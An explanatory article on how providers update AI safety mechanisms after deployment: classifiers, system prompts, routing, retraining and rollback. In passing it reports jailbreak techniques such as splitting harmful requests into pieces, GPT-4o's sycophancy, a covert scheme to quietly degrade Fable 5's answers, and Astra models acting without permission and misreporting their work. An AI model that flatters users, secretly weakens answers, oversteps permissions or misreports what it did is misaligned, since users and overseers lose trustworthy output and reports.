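# Updating the safety mechanisms of AI systems, hardware and APIs after deployment

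## What a deployed AI system consists of and who can change it

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model, its written instructions, filters, the service that runs the model, the programs that call that service, and the chips it all runs on. Companies keep changing these parts after release. Many of the changes concern safety mechanisms, which are any parts of the system that should prevent or limit harm, such as a model's training to refuse certain requests or a permission check before a payment. A safety update is any change to such a mechanism after release, including one that makes it less strict, such as changing a filter so that it no longer blocks harmless chemistry homework.

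The provider is the company that offers a model to customers, usually the one that trained it. A host is a company that serves a model, and it may not be the provider. For example, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock serves Claude models that Anthropic trained. A rollback deliberately returns a deployed system to an earlier version. Retirement is the date after which a provider no longer serves a version, and deprecation is the notice that comes before it.

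### The layers

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of nine providers and seven hosts, sorts changes after release into three groups: changes to the model, changes to the system around it (instructions, filters, routing, tools), and differences between the interfaces through which people use it, such as a chatbot and an API. A finer division also includes the customer's own software and the hardware. The speeds in the table are approximate.

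| Layer | Who can change it | Usual speed | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Weeks to retrain, about a day to roll back | Nothing, unless it has chosen to stay on one version |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the application | Hours | Edit its own prompt, if it wrote one |
| Safety classifiers | Provider or host | Hours to days | Nothing |
| Routing | Provider or host | Hours to days | Usually nothing |
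| Tools and retrieval | Mostly the customer | Minutes to weeks | Make the change |
| Host | The host | Days to months | Sometimes move to another version |
| API | Provider or host | Weeks to months | Often rewrite some code |
| Customer's application | The customer | Its own release schedule | Make the change |
| Firmware | The chip maker writes it, the machine's owner installs it | Weeks to months | Install it, if it owns the machines |
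| Silicon | No one, after manufacture | The next generation of chips | Replace the hardware |

The model itself consists of weights, billions of numbers set by training that turn an input into an output. A fixed set of weights with its own identifier is called a snapshot. A developer changes the model's behavior by training the weights further and releasing the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Engineers train the model on example answers, then have it answer prompts, score those answers with a set of reward signals, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The updated model goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year. OpenAI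 continues to update released models, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's message and that sets its role and limits. It can be edited without training the model. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, published a comparison of the prompts before and after the edit. The earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. A provider writes the system prompt for its own chatbot, but a company that builds on the model usually writes its own and has to fix it itself.

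Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs and can block or reroute a request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes several designs. Some are general language models instructed to judge a text, others are models trained only for that job, and the ones that need the least computing power are probes, small detectors that read the main model's internal activity. A provider can retrain a classifier, or change the score at which it blocks, without changing the main model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" tripped a filter on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, and that within days the same question got a normal answer.

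Routing determines which model answers. When a classifier flags a request, the service may send it to a less capable model. This is called fallback. Anthropic at first hid one such switch, which applied to people using Fable 5 to develop their own AI models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the switch visible that week and return a reason to programs as well as people. Visibility matters to anyone measuring the system. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered them. According to an Anthropic help page, switching is on by default for the later Claude Opus 5, but users can turn it off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

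Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a database lookup or a payment. Retrieval fetches documents or stored memories into the model's input. The safety mechanisms here are mostly permissions, for instance a rule that a person must approve an action before it runs, and they limit the damage when a refusal or a filter fails. Whoever runs the application controls most of this layer. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, points out that stored context can change a system's behaviour after the weights have passed a safety evaluation, because a poisoned memory can carry an error from one session to the next while the weights stay fixed. Qiu therefore wants separate audit trails for rolling back stored data and rolling back the model, since restoring an earlier model does not repair a corrupt memory.

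Providers also add controls around tools. With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring of every outside request in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that if the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but a task sent through the API stops. Customers' programs therefore have to handle these interruptions.

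The host runs the model on its own machines and can set its own content filters and retirement date. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies default content filtering that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model behaves differently on the two services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

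An API, or application programming interface, is the set of rules by which a customer's program sends requests and reads replies. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, since November 2026, the API discards the model's earlier reasoning if the customer's program has edited the conversation's history. The customer's application, the next layer, can become outdated when the model changes. The article reports that OpenAI suggests developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra revisit instructions such as "be concise", because the new model is already briefer than its predecessors.

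All of this runs on processors and their firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls how its hardware starts and runs. The manufacturer writes each new version and signs it cryptographically so that the chip can reject forgeries. The owner of the machine decides when to install it, and installation often requires a restart. The circuits cannot be changed after manufacture. If they contain a flaw, the manufacturer may be able to work around it in firmware or other software. Otherwise, the owner can only accept the flaw or replace the chip.

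### Three kinds of update

How far an update spreads depends mostly on who has to act. In a central update, the provider or host changes the running service, and every customer gets the new version at the next request, along with any faults in it. Classifiers, routing and the provider's own system prompts are updated this way, as are weights behind an alias, a stable name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. The customer has no say and may never hear of the change, in which case Abraham and Bucknall call it a silent update.

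Other updates take effect only when the customer acts. After the provider publishes new firmware or a new version of an API, the customer has to install it or rewrite a program to use it. Customers can also delay model updates by pinning, which means calling one snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning protects the customer's product from unexpected changes, but it also keeps the product from receiving improvements to the model's own refusals. It works only until the provider retires the snapshot and stops serving it, whether or not the customer is ready. The provider can still change other parts of the service in the meantime, such as a classifier in front of the pinned model.

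Finally, there are parts that no one can change, most clearly circuits. Downloaded weights come close, because the developer cannot alter a copy on somebody else's disk, although the person who holds it can.

### One request through every layer

A hypothetical bank runs its support assistant on a model that it rents through a cloud host. In the bank's app, a customer asks the assistant to raise her transfer limit and send £2,000 to her sister.

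The app checks the customer's login, adds the bank's system prompt and a list of tools the model may call, and sends everything to the host's API. The API checks the bank's credentials and reads which model the bank has requested. A classifier scores the message for signs of misuse. The score is low, so the router passes the request to the main model; a high score might have sent it to a weaker model or stopped it. Meanwhile, retrieval has added the bank's policy on transfer limits. The model processes all of this text and produces a call to the transfer tool. The bank's payment system does not execute the call until the customer confirms on her phone, because a change of limit needs a second confirmation. The payment then goes through, the model writes a reply, a classifier screens it, and the app displays it. The computation ran on chips whose firmware the host installed, perhaps months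 ago.

Suppose a fraudster finds a wording that makes the model report the phone confirmation as complete when it is not. The most dependable fix is for the bank to have its payment system verify the confirmation directly, whatever the model outputs, and the bank can do this on its own. It can also add a warning to the system prompt within the hour, though the model may not always follow it. The provider can train a classifier to catch the wording, which would protect every other bank on the service without any action on their part. The developer can retrain the model to resist this whole type of trick, but if the bank has pinned its snapshot, it won't benefit until it switches to the new version.

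Other faults would leave the bank with fewer options. If the policy document gave the wrong limit, only the bank could correct it. If the weakness were in how the chip separates customers' data, the bank could only ask the chip maker to write new firmware and the host to install it. If firmware could not fix the weakness, the host would have to take the chips out of service.

### Why changing a model is not like patching software

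Ordinary software also suffers regressions, where something works worse after an update than it did before. But a programmer can read the lines that changed and compare the program's output with a specification. Language models have no full specification. Developers publish guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but no document can list the right answer to every message. Engineers also cannot in general find the few weights that hold one rule and edit only those, and training a model to change one behaviour can affect all the others.

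For example, OpenAI produced the flattering version of GPT-4o by combining several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It also took time to find the faulty layer. An OpenAI employee quoted by Willison first attributed the problem to the system prompt, but in a fuller account days later, the company attributed it mainly to training.

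Safety fixes have side effects of the same sort. Developers can keep training a model against newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get past its refusals), but the Frontier Model Forum warns that the model may then become over-cautious and refuse legitimate medical questions. A similar trade-off contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but it sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its resistance to jailbreaks had also declined, so OpenAI adjusted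 its refusals.

Updating a model's weights alone can also weaken a filter that relies on probes. Probes read the model's internal activity, so they generally need retraining for each new version.

A software patch can eliminate a vulnerability, while retraining a model makes a failure less likely. On OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through the model's own refusals. Developers rerun old jailbreaks on each new model to check whether known failures have returned. These checks can miss new failures, such as the one in April 2025, which nobody had written a test for.

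### Deployment corrections

Planning for such failures in advance was a fairly new subject when O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, took it up at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Most work at the time concerned testing before release. The three argued that such testing would always miss something, partly because users go on finding ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to tools. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity, where a team prepares, monitors, acts and then repairs, and they listed what a developer could do to a model already in use:

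- Restrict users, by blocking particular people or groups or by keeping access only for an approved list.
- Cap the number of prompts, calls, end users or applications.
- Restrict features: shorten the text a model can take in, filter its outputs, withdraw customers' ability to retrain it, limit how far it acts on its own, or try to train a dangerous capability out of it.
- Restrict uses, for instance by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off tools.
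- Shut the model down, which can mean withdrawing it from the market, powering off the servers, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

One of their scenarios combines these measures. A company raises its hourly cap on prompts, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It spends several months tracing the culprits and then lifts the cap.

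Most measures on the list take away access without changing the model. This makes them quick, but honest users lose the same features. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted the scheme and stressed that it depends on thresholds for acting and continuous logs that show when a model has crossed one. By 2026 companies were using measures from both ends of the range. OpenAI had Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considered risky, and Anthropic at one point withdrew its latest Claude models altogether, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* mentions.

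O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models whose developer controls access, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on downloaded weights. They also expected withdrawal to get harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses depended on either. Withdrawing a model used in a bank's support desk or an emergency service would be harder, and they advised developers to write the right to restrict access into their contracts and to agree beforehand on what customers will use if the model is withdrawn.

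## Safety updates outside the model: classifiers, instructions and routing

Withdrawing a model or its tools affects every customer. Most safety updates are narrower. The provider changes a classifier, the system prompt or the routing without changing the model. These updates are quick to make and easy to undo, but the usual complaint is that they block people who were doing nothing wrong.

### How a provider updates a classifier

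An update begins with a failure, either a harmful request that got through (a miss) or a harmless request that the classifier blocked (a false alarm). Providers learn of failures from customers, paid testers, published research and checks on past conversations. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco tracks new attacks. Software gathers new papers and security reports every night and scores each attack by priority, and an analyst takes up the highest-scoring ones.

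The next step is to write down what the classifier should have done. Anthropic keeps these rules in a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. The chemical weapons constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows explaining high-school chemistry but blocks purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

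Engineers then need examples of both permitted and prohibited content, and they generate most of them. A language model without refusal training writes requests in each category and answers to them, and another model removes any answers that are refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in different forms. The engineers add harmless conversations and train a small language model on all of it.

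The trained classifier gives each text a score and blocks texts that reach a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the ones that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was a rise of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate on a set of ordinary multi-turn chats. The service around the classifier needs testing too. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version, and one report appeared to show a complete break. The company then found that its system had kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the answer.

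Even a classifier that passes these tests can behave unexpectedly on real traffic, so careful providers run the old and new versions side by side. Cisco never edits a version that customers are using. It installs the new version alongside the old one in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic but blocks nothing. Engineers compare the two versions' verdicts, then move customers over gradually. The old version keeps running unchanged, so engineers can roll back by returning traffic to it. The process takes several days to several weeks. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by citing security companies whose faulty updates broke their customers' critical systems.

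When a threat must be blocked before the classifier can be retrained, Cisco's analysts write a signature, a fixed text pattern like those antivirus programs look for. A signature needs no training, and analysts can run it over every stored prompt to see exactly which verdicts would change. An attacker may get around it by rewording the prompt, but it serves as a stopgap until the retrained classifier is ready.

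### From one example to a working defence

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how much a provider can learn from a single attack. Some of the best defences of the time had been broken within hours of release, and the paper proposed that developers put less hope in a perfect defence and more effort into noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

They took six kinds of jailbreak and showed each defence one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per kind, keeping the style of the example and changing the harmful aim. Five defences used this material:

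- text patterns, much like Cisco's signatures;
- a classifier retrained on the examples and variants;
- a simpler statistical classifier working on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- an unchanged classifier that received the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt;
- a protective instruction added to the end of the user's prompt.

The tests used GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The retrained classifier did best, cutting the success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds more than 240-fold and that of modified attacks, such as one that disguised the request with a different code, more than 15-fold. Text patterns also worked well on the original kinds of attack, but they lost much more of their effect on the modified ones than the classifier did, which supports using them only as a stopgap.

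All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals, but Peng and colleagues note that this was partly because its training included chats from the same collection they used to count refusals. The study also assumed that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. In a live service, an attack that nobody notices can't be used to update the defences.

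*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on customer traffic and has produced most updates to the safety classifier of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April. The updates cover new jailbreaks and new categories of harmful content. A bank, for example, might notice requests for help with gambling in its own traffic. To find categories that no customer has reported, software looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ in meaning from everything in the training data.

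Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and collecting examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, in five hours. Checking and selecting them takes another three hours, and training the classifier takes six, for a total of 16 hours. Some updates need a further eight hours of reinforcement learning on examples, which penalises misses more than false alarms. Staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat.

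The selection step is the most original part. A classifier facing an unfamiliar threat usually errs in one direction. Sangfor's original version caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, but it blocked 67% of harmless requests that used a new style of role-play. The system therefore runs the current classifier eight times on every new example. It keeps all the examples with wrong or uncertain results, plus a share of the easy ones, with more from whichever category, harmful or harmless, the classifier already handles well. Keeping only the hard examples made the result eight or nine points worse on the scale Sangfor uses to decide on release.

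That scale is the F1 score, which combines *R*, the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, with *P*, the share of its blocks that are correct.

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A new version of the classifier can be released only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. For example, a classifier scores 95 if it blocks 96% of harmful requests and 94% of the requests it blocks are harmful. If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it scores between 90 and 95, or loses more than five points on an earlier threat, the system tries reinforcement learning. After two failures, a person takes over.

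Between April and June, 15 threats needed an update, and the system resolved 14 without a person taking over. The remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, went to Sangfor's security staff after the system failed twice to resolve it. The old process had handled three or four threats a month.

Ming and colleagues tested six of the threats in detail. Most of the test sets came from real customer traffic held out of training, and three more reproduced published attacks. Every update scored above 95 on the threat it targeted, and the score for one category rose from 22 to 99. The earlier gains lasted because each version is trained from scratch on everything collected so far. The final version beat the original or came within a quarter of a point of it on each of six public benchmarks used to check for regressions.

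These results are good but have some limits. The 16 to 24 hours start when staff take up a threat, and they exclude both the time before anyone noticed it and the company's release review. The system handles only single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attackers who spread a request over a long conversation. The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could add up over many updates, although that did not happen in these six. The false-alarm rates on two of the test sets were 1.5% and 1.7%, but each of those sets concentrates on one threat, so the rates give little indication of how often the classifier stops ordinary customers.

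### What false alarms cost

Anthropic has published figures on that question for two generations of its classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, no outside tester found a method that got an early prototype of the first generation to allow detailed answers to all ten test questions about weapons. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. The improved classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

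Attackers had learned to get past the first generation of classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation that fixes both weaknesses with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This classifier was harder to fool but needed about 50% more compute, which a two-stage design brought back down. A probe that uses almost no compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. The table gives the paper's comparison of the versions.

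| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computing at about 1% and describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The saving in computing is real, but the two refusal rates are not directly comparable. The 0.38% comes from a small sample of conversations and a classifier for chemical weapons, while the 0.05% comes from a month of live requests and also covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. In the table, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate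 versions refused less than the final one. The security result in the last row rests on one serious break in 198,000 attempts, and one break is too few to show that the probe made the system safer than the version before it.

A service that handles 10 million requests a day would wrongly refuse 38,000 of them at a rate of 0.38%, and 5,000 at 0.05%. If one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 95% of those, it would make 95 correct blocks a day. About one block in 400 would be correct at the higher rate, and about one in 54 at the lower rate. Even a very good classifier would be wrong nearly every time it blocks a request, because real attempts are so rare.

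The errors also vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemist would see refusals far more often than average.

### Claude Fable 5

Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic used fallback when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. New classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of rival frontier models. Anthropic's apps sent most flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Programs that used the API got a refusal unless their developers had set up fallback.

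Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. At launch, it admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. For biology, it blocked almost everything. It later explained that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Fable 5 treated requests about developing frontier models differently. It would still answer them itself, but less well, and the user would not know. Willison (2026) pointed this out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoting the model's 319-page system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a release. The system card listed three ways of weakening the answers: altering the prompt, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, or training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected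 the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company restricted this work because helping other developers build powerful models faster could be dangerous if their safeguards are weaker. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the people most willing to break the terms would ignore them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, with few false alarms, and be ready sooner.

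Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, argued that medical research would suffer because much of it now involves building AI.

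The case against secrecy seems stronger than the case for it. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it and build on it. Users also can't report false alarms they don't notice, so nobody outside the company could check the claim that there would be few.

Anthropic backed down almost immediately, apologising on 10 June for having made "the wrong tradeoff". According to the system card of 11 June, these requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop. Howard's point about the imbalance of power still applies.

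The next update made the safeguards stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

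Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update in the other direction. Staff rewrote the biology rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, then retrained and tested the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask about lab results, symptoms and most of what a biology student would study, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. The update reached Anthropic's own services first and other hosts later.

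The 85% fall in fallbacks measures convenience, and the announcement is less precise about safety. It says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. Simply shifting the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but caused more misses, so an outsider would need the miss rate as well as the fall in fallbacks to confirm Anthropic's explanation.

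Anthropic has also changed the routing, so flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. The choice of fallback model affects safety because a better model makes false alarms less of a nuisance but also gives more help to anyone whose harmful request the classifier has caught.

Users still face some drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. In some categories, including biology, customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks before the model produces any output, even when the question is harmless. The company charges for these requests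 to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive.

### Changing the instructions

Editing the system prompt is the fastest fix because the new text takes effect as soon as the provider deploys it. OpenAI used it as a first response to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Anthropic similarly gave Fable 5 new instructions in Claude.ai after tests showed that the underlying model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models and had room to improve on child safety. Anthropic reports that the instructions largely resolved these problems and that it is working on a fix in training for future models.

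Adding an instruction is also the weakest fix, because the model may give it too little weight, especially in a long conversation or when a user argues against it. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, adding a protective instruction to each prompt stopped fewer attacks than retraining the classifier did. Instructions also don't carry over to other products. Anthropic's new instructions apply to Claude.ai, so a counselling app built on the same model keeps the original weakness unless its developer notices the problem and writes similar instructions.

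### Who may authorise a change

Most providers have their own staff decide on updates. At Cisco, the threat intelligence team and the people responsible for the detection models review the differences between the old and new versions before the new one handles live traffic. Sangfor has automated more of the process, but a person must still confirm each threat before an update can start. Ming and colleagues deliberately keep this step because it makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the system's training data with misleading traffic.

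Urgent changes need a faster procedure. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids, Anthropic plans to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. Reducing false alarms takes longer and can come afterwards.

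Governments have begun to take part in these updates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new Fable 5 safeguards in June, and Anthropic has promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them independently. Although that promise is voluntary, the export controls kept Fable 5 off the market until the government was satisfied, which came close to requiring government approval for a classifier update.

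Customers have much less control. They can turn off automatic switching, but not the classifier. But Anthropic runs verification programmes through which security and life-science professionals can apply for less restrictive safeguards on some models.

Technical reviewers can judge whether a classifier follows its rules, but that doesn't settle whether the rules are right, and rules in this layer are easy to change. One of the six threats in Sangfor's tests was a political category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty. The system added it by the same process as the jailbreaks, and the same security team confirmed it. Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI development was also partly a rule about its competitors, and the company both introduced and withdrew the hidden version on its own authority.

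## Safety updates to the model: retraining, staged release and rollback

A classifier can block a bad answer but can't make the model give a better one. When a model flatters its users or responds badly to someone in distress, the provider can adjust the system prompt as a temporary fix, but a lasting one usually requires retraining the model. However, retraining can undo safety behaviour that worked before.

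### How retraining causes regressions

Each training step slightly shifts a very large number of weights in the direction that makes the preferred answers more likely. The same weights help produce answers on other subjects, so those answers shift too. Training corrects these side effects only where its examples or reward signals cover them. If nothing in the new training rewards the model for refusing to write threats, that refusal can weaken without anyone noticing. Researchers call the severe form of this problem catastrophic forgetting.

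Developers can limit the loss of old behaviour during retraining by mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or freezing some weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of these methods guarantees that the old behaviour survives, so developers still have to repeat their safety tests after each update.

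Those tests have found regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model's safety training focused on whether the answer was safe, while earlier training had focused on whether to refuse the request. The main chat model handled requests about crime better than GPT-4o, but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. After staff read the sexual content, OpenAI judged it to be of low severity, and it promised improvements in both categories.

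A later version of a model can also lose some of the gains from a safety update. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it reports that responses falling short of its standards dropped by 65–80%. The next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on mental health tests, but better than the August one. Early measurements on live traffic suggested that it did slightly better than the October model, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

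### Counting changed outcomes

Average scores can hide this kind of change, because gains on some requests cancel losses on others. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose counting the changes themselves. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The drift between two consecutive versions is the probability that they choose differently:

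*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

A developer estimates *D* as the share of requests in a fixed test set whose outcome changes between versions. Suppose the old version refuses 100 of 1,000 test requests. The new version also refuses 100, but it answers 20 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 10%, but *D* is 40/1,000, or 4%.

The number doesn't show whether the 40 changes were improvements. Abbas and colleagues intend it for finding requests that someone should inspect. It also gives every change equal weight, so a new answer about nerve gas counts the same as a needless refusal. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so even an unchanged model will show some drift when compared with itself. A developer has to measure that drift first.

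More seriously, *D* doesn't measure changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If one version urges a user to see a doctor before stopping their medication and the next congratulates them for stopping, both responses count as answers, so *D* doesn't change. It would have missed most of GPT-4o's flattery. Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring whether answers are correct and adding new test requests to the fixed set. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

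### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to rule out some regressions before training begins. They look for a region around the current weights in which every model still meets a chosen requirement, then keep the update inside that region.

The developer first chooses an error measure and a limit, for example at most 10% wrong answers on an existing task. The software then sets a permitted range for each weight. To check these ranges, it runs the test examples through the network using ranges in place of single numbers, which gives the worst-case error across all combinations of permitted weights. It makes the ranges as wide as it can while keeping that error within the limit. The developer can then train on any new data by any method. If a weight ends up outside its range, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

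The guarantee is that, for all weights θ′ in the permitted region *T*, the expected error on the old task stays within the limit:

E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct answer. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the new training data. But it applies only to the requirement and the kind of input the developer specified, and the original model must already meet the requirement. The test examples must also be independent samples of the inputs that matter, and they won't represent jailbreaks invented later.

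Because the developer has only a finite number of examples, the measured worst case must be below the limit by a margin. For an error between 0 and 1, *N* examples and a permitted probability β of being wrong, the margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 1.2 percentage points, which is tolerable for a requirement of 90% accuracy. For a failure that must stay below one in 100,000, about 15 billion examples would be needed by the same formula.

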